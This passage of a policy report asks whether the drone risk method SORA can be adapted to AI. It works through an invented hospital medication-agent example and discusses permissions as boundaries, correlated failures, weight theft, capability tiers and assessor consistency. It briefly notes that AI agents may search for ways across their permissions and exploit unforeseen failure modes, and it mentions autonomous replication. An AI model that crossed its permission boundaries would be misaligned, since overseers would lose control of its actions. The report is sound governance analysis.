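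The schemes can be compared on three features of SORA:

| Scheme | Derives a level from stated parameters | Gives credit for mitigations | Output fixes the evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's machine-learning guidance | Yes, from criticality and authority | Partly: a backup can cover some gaps in evidence | Yes, objective by objective |
| Khlaaf | Partly: an index for each hazard, but no overall level | Yes, by recalculating the index | No |
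| EU AI Act | No, mainly from a list of purposes | Not in the classification, with narrow exemptions | Yes, but largely one set for all high-risk systems |
| CORTEX | Yes, a score for each vulnerability | Yes, but with little effect | No |

EASA's guidance is the closest to SORA. It can build on aviation's established ways of rating how serious a failure would be, whereas the general schemes have no equally settled scale.

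### One agent in two deployments

The following example and its numbers were invented for this report and do not come from a published method. A hospital uses a language-model agent, which can carry out tasks in other software, to draft internal notes. Later, the hospital lets the same agent change patients' medication orders.

| SORA input | Drafting notes | Changing medication orders | Is there an agreed measure for AI? |
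|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the operation | Files it reads, staff who use the notes | Wards, drugs, permissions, approvals | Several formats, no common standard |
| People exposed | No patients directly | Patients whose orders it can change | Easy to count, but no agreed bands |
| Size and speed of the drone | Length and number of notes | Danger of the drugs, changes per hour | No |
| Ground-risk mitigations | Staff read each draft | Pharmacist review, dose limits | Testable locally, but no agreed credit |
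| Encounters with crewed aircraft | No clear counterpart | Perhaps conflicting changes by doctors | No |
| Containment | No write access to patient records | Access to certain wards and drugs only | Access controls exist, but no agreed levels |

SORA scores a drone by its top speed, even if the operator promises to fly slower. This suggests that the hospital in the first deployment should score its agent by its permissions rather than its instructions. An agent that can write to medication orders would count as a medication agent even if staff had told it only to draft notes. Removing that access would lower the agent's risk score, as flying over a controlled ground area does for a drone, provided nobody copied the notes into patients' records.

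For the second deployment, the hospital could use a calculation like the one behind the SAIL. Suppose it accepts one serious injury per million changes, and one in 100 wrong changes that reach a patient causes such an injury. Then at most one change in 10,000 may be wrong and reach a patient. If pharmacists catch 90% of wrong changes, the agent may make one wrong change in 1,000. By the statistical rule that applies to flight hours, about 3,000 error-free changes would give 95% confidence that the agent meets this limit.

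The hospital could estimate the share of errors that pharmacists catch by adding deliberate errors to a test system. It would also have to check whether the pharmacists and the automatic dose limits catch the same errors. If they do, counting both in full would overstate the protection, as SORA may do with roofs and parachutes. However, no authority has set the target of one injury per million changes or defined a "wrong" change when two competent doctors would prescribe differently.

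## Whether SORA's assumptions hold for AI

A safety panel of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, reviewed SORA. ICAO's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA)* (2022) describes the method as widely adopted and fairly straightforward for people who know it, but usable only for drones. The method's theory could extend to other new kinds of aviation, though even that would require "significant changes".

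The panel contrasted SORA with the general risk assessments in ICAO's safety manual. Those suit any type of risk, but they usually examine one change in a system that already has rules for everything else. Drones had no consistent rules for manufacturing, training or airworthiness, so JARUS built a single assessment to cover them all. AI regulators face a similar lack of consistent rules, which is part of SORA's appeal, but SORA's tables make sense only for drones.

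An AI version of SORA would need its own tables, and they would work only if SORA's assumptions also held for AI. SORA assumes that assessors can tell from the setting how bad a failure could be, and that the operator can enforce a boundary. It also assumes that harms are sudden, countable and largely independent, that danger starts with deployment, and that different assessors will reach the same result.

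### Does the setting show how bad a failure could be?

A drone's size and speed and the number of people below it limit how many people a crash is likely to kill. An assessor can estimate the likely deaths without knowing why the drone might fail.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for assessing AI by operation. A single general-purpose model can write children's stories, draft legal documents, produce software and screen job applicants. The stories may be unsuitable for children, the legal drafts may contain invented facts, and the software may have security holes. A rule for the whole model can't address these differences, so it has to be based on what the uses share, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. Those properties are easy to measure but often poor indicators of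 harm. Wang and colleagues call the resulting rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", and recommend regulating uses and their impacts instead.

A use of a general-purpose model is hard to assess. If a system has one task, evaluators know what to measure and which inputs to cover. They can compare its answers with known outcomes that the developer kept out of the training data, and they can repeat each other's tests. A general-purpose model has no single task, so evaluators test broad capabilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions. Evaluators may learn little from the results about how the model will perform in a particular hospital or bank.

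A company can reuse a model and adapt it with further training without knowing how the developer built it, and the developer may not know what the company will use it for. A drone operator also depends on evidence from the designer, but with AI there may be several more companies between the developer and the company that deploys the model. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to decide who is responsible.

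Unlike harm from a falling drone, harm from an AI system may also spread well beyond the setting where the system is used. If a coding assistant introduces a security hole into one company's software, every customer who installs that software gets the hole too.

Wang and colleagues respond that regulators should look at the whole "risk chain" of a use, including the safeguards around the AI system. This is feasible if the deployer decides what the system is for. A hospital can list the drugs and patients its medication agent handles and test the agent on realistic orders. It is much less feasible for a public chatbot, because users choose the tasks. SORA scores a flight by the most densely populated part of its area. By the same logic, an assessor would have to score the chatbot by the most dangerous thing users could get it to do, which comes close to classifying the model by its capabilities.

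### Can the operator enforce a boundary?

Population density is useful to SORA only because the drone is supposed to stay in a known area. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to the operational volume is its set of permissions: the files it can read, the programs it can run and the accounts it can use. Conventional software outside the model can enforce these limits, so the operator need not rely on the model's judgement. In one respect this boundary is firmer than a drone's, because wind and momentum can carry a drone out of its area, whereas a properly configured database rejects every write command from an account without write access.

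But permissions limit an agent's actions, not all of their consequences. An agent that can send emails or run code may affect systems that nobody thought to list. Broad access also tends to make agents more useful, so operators have a reason to grant it.

An AI agent pursuing a goal may also search for a way across its boundaries, whereas JARUS assumes that runaway drones cross theirs at random. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* warns that an AI system can "discover and exploit previously unknown failure modes", for instance by finding a way to meet its objective that the designers did not foresee. Averaging the danger over everything the agent might reach, as SORA does for the area around a flight, could therefore greatly understate the risk.

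Computer security specialists are used to this problem because they have to assume that an attacker will search for the weakest point. They can test an agent's permissions on the same assumption. The boundary assumption is therefore reasonable for an agent with few, well-tested permissions, although a successful test would show only that the testers had found no way out, and would not give a stable failure rate like that of a mechanical part. SORA offers little guidance on such testing because it excludes security.

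### Are the harms sudden, countable and independent?

Some AI harms resemble the ones SORA counts. For example, a wrong medication order can injure a patient within hours, and a hospital can count such errors. But many hospitals may use the same model, so a faulty update could reach all of them on the same day.

A target rate does not reveal this danger. To take invented numbers, suppose 10,000 hospitals use an agent, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure in a given year:

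10,000 hospitals × 1/10,000 = 1 expected failure per year

If 10,000 hospitals each have a 0.01% chance of failing in a given year and the failures are independent, the chance that more than five fail in the same year is about 0.06%. If every failure comes from a single shared fault, there is a 0.01% chance each year that all 10,000 fail together, and otherwise none fail. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, but only the shared fault could disable a whole health system.

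SORA partly addresses failures that share a cause. When several drones fly together, for example in a light show, EASA recommends checking for "common mode failures", in which one cause affects many aircraft, and adapting the method in consultation with the authority. This advice covers drones within one operation, but not separate operators who install the same faulty software. For AI, an authority could require developers to release updates gradually and stop at the first sign of trouble, but a hospital applying for approval could not promise this on the developer's behalf.

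Updates also weaken the evidence. If an agent makes 3,000 medication changes without an error, that is evidence about that version of the model, but perhaps not about the next one. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* says the usual calculations of time between failures are insufficient for modern AI, partly because further training and new releases can change how a system makes decisions.

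Harms to rights are even harder to fit into a numerical target. A recruitment system might reject qualified older applicants for years without anyone noticing, because each rejection looks ordinary. SORA can leave harms other than deaths to separate rules, but an AI regulator that did the same would miss much of what makes recruitment or credit scoring risky.

In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) propose different methods for different harms. Their memo draws on a meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative organised for experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. They favour numerical estimates where data allow them, as with cyberattacks, where organisations already report incidents and minor harms will probably appear before major ones. They regard damage to fundamental rights as inherently qualitative. For such risks, assessors could describe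 a set of harmful scenarios and assign the top tier to a scenario that occurs in full and lower tiers to partial versions.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* offers a more optimistic view of quantifying AI risk. It recommends estimating likelihood and severity in coarse bands, such as powers of ten, when there is little or no past data. SORA's ground risk classes are about equally coarse, so imprecision need not rule out a similar approach for AI. Finding a common unit of harm is harder, because there is no agreed number of unfair job rejections that equals one death.

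A risk assessment for AI could avoid that calculation by rating physical harm and harm to rights separately and using the higher of the two levels, as SORA does with ground and air risk. Someone would still have to decide how much discrimination belongs at the same level as a given chance of death. Caputo and colleagues argue that governments and public deliberation, rather than companies, should settle how much risk is acceptable.

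### Does the danger begin with deployment?

An authority can wait to assess a drone's risk until someone plans a flight, because a drone in a warehouse endangers nobody outside. But an AI model can be dangerous before its developer releases it. The developer's staff may already be using it, and thieves might copy its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run it without applying for approval. Thieves can also make as many copies of the weights as they like, which they can't do with a stolen drone.

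Internal use fits SORA better than theft does. SORA can cover experimental flights, and it gives a closed test range a low score because no outsiders are present. An authority could also treat a developer's internal use as an operation, but it should give that use a similarly low score only if the system is closed off from outsiders. An internal agent with access to the internet or to the company's products may not qualify. Theft does not fit at all, because a thief never applies for approval and so is not restrained by the conditions attached to it.

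Capability-based tiers address this by classifying the model before deployment. Caputo and colleagues want developers to forecast a model's abilities from its planned computing power, data and architecture, and to assign the model a provisional tier before training begins. Protection against theft could then start at once. Developers would test the model again during and after training, and reassess it after release if, for example, someone found a new way around its safeguards.

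Developers' own frameworks already rely mostly on capability tests. Caputo and colleagues cite the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which has a category for a system's ability to replicate and adapt autonomously. That ability would matter wherever the model was running. Wang and colleagues' objection to model-level rules is weaker against capability tests, because a dangerous ability is much more closely connected to a particular harm than a model's size is.

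Still, capability tests establish only a lower bound on what a model can do, since testers may fail to elicit some of its abilities. They can also miss dangers in a model whose abilities are uneven. The risk also depends on who has access, what those people can already do and how well potential victims can defend themselves. Caputo and colleagues therefore want tiers to reflect deployment conditions as well, which would mean assessing some of the same factors as an operation-based method.

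SORA leaves the most dangerous flights to certification. AI regulators could similarly assess most deployments by use and reserve approval of the model itself for the most dangerous cases. The EU AI Act already combines use-based categories with separate duties for providers of general-purpose models.

But AI would need the two checks in a different order. In drone regulation, the planned flight determines whether the aircraft needs a certificate. If a model is dangerous enough to be worth stealing, someone has to check it before there is any planned deployment to assess. AI regulation would also have to credit safeguards differently. SORA lowers the risk score of a drone with a good parachute, but a thief may be able to strip the safeguards from a model. Caputo and colleagues conclude that as long as attackers can do this, an extremely capable model may remain in an unacceptable risk tier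 whatever safeguards the developer adds.

### Do different assessors reach the same class?

*Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) tested how consistently people classify AI. The study came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which developed the classification frameworks with the OECD and the US Department of Homeland Security. Aiken recruited 361 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small tasks, and they made 1,831 classifications. Each person used one of four randomly assigned frameworks to classify three to five real systems from short descriptions. The systems included a missile defence system, a credit scorer and AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go.

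Three of the frameworks covered only autonomy and impact. The fourth had nine dimensions, including the sector, the user, the structure of the data and the way the model learned. Aiken called a result consistent if at least 65% of people chose the same level. The nine-dimension framework produced consistent results for 51% of the items, and the best of the other three did so for 44%.

People were better at classifying a system's deployment context than its technical traits. With the best simple framework, the average person matched the experts on 73% of the impact ratings but only 48% of the autonomy ratings. For three systems, people's answers about data structure were no better than random. The one exception was a system's task, such as forecasting or recognition, a technical trait that people identified well.

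This somewhat supports classifying AI by its setting. However, a result could count as consistent even if a third of people disagreed with it, which is far too many for a licensing system. Trained assessors with full applications might do better than members of the public with short descriptions, but Aiken could not test this properly because only 11 US officials responded. The experts also disagreed among themselves in some cases.

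SORA leaves less to judgement, at least at the start. Two applicants with the same drone and the same population map should get the same intrinsic ground risk score. But according to EASA, census maps typically show commercial, industrial and recreational areas as unpopulated, even though these places can be crowded at certain times of day.

More disagreement can arise when authorities judge mitigations and evidence. PRIO's *Disharmony in Harmonized EU Rules* reports that an official from the German Aerospace Center called for standardisation so that all authorities would judge assessments alike. National practice can also differ from SORA. The method does not require restricted airspace for flights beyond the pilot's sight, but in April 2025 Trafikstyrelsen's *SORA*, the Danish authority's guide for applicants, stated that such flights needed it. Later that year EASA (2025) presented version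 2.5 as leaving less room for interpretation, and launched a tool that automates the method.

Approvals can also be slow. Trafikstyrelsen told applicants under version 2.0 to expect a wait of 4 to 12 months, though it added that cases often stall because applicants do not return corrections promptly. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) publishes quarterly figures for its version of SORA, in the CAA's *Service standards* and the more recent CAA's *Our service standards*:

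| | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 62 | 75 | 79 |
| Approvals | 18 | 34 | 56 |
| Share issued in under 90 days | 50% | 12.5% | 30.35% |

Approvals tripled between the first and last of these quarters, so the low recent shares may partly reflect the authority working through older cases. By contrast, applications under a pre-defined risk assessment, which covers common flights within the pilot's sight, took 25 minutes on average in the latest quarter. This suggests authorities can act quickly once they have worked out the safety measures for a whole type of operation.

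The charges rise with the SAIL. The CAA's *Charges for a UK SORA-based Operational Authorisation* sets the initial fee for 2026/27 at £2,422 for SAIL I, £10,380 for SAIL III and £17,300 for SAIL V or VI, and the CAA may add £346 for each extra hour of assessment.

SORA is also a burden on applicants. Habibi, Rao and colleagues (2023), who obtained an approval for their research flights, found in *On SORA for High-Risk UAV Operations under New EU Regulations* that preparing the application took a lot of time, expert knowledge and repeated revision. The industry position paper AME (2026) attributes some delays to uncertainty over whether applicants may hire outside assessors directly. *Has UK SORA Made Drone Safety Better*, an opinion piece in sUAS News by a writer who uses the name "Not a UAS Consultant", claims that many operators cannot realistically complete a SORA without specialist help.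 It gives no figures for this, and the official figures do not show how much applicants spend on consultants.

These problems would be more serious for AI if every deployment needed its own assessment. The CAA received 79 SORA applications in the busiest of the three quarters, whereas a single general-purpose model may have thousands of business users. Autonomy Global's *Global Standards, Open Source, Risk and the Forging the New Digital Airspace*, a trade press article, reports that even the drone industry and its regulators doubt they can expand if every scenario needs a "handcrafted safety assessment".

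Authorities also have to check what operators do after approval. In a survey of 18 national aviation authorities, the Flight Safety Foundation's *Closing the Gap Between Approval and Assurance* (2026) found that this oversight remains a key challenge. The Foundation began its study because some operators, mostly in humanitarian work, were approved under SORA and then audited under a different safety standard, which often led to conflicting recommendations. Oversight would probably be even harder for AI, because a developer could update a model several times during a 12-month authorisation, and any update might change how the model behaves in an approved deployment.
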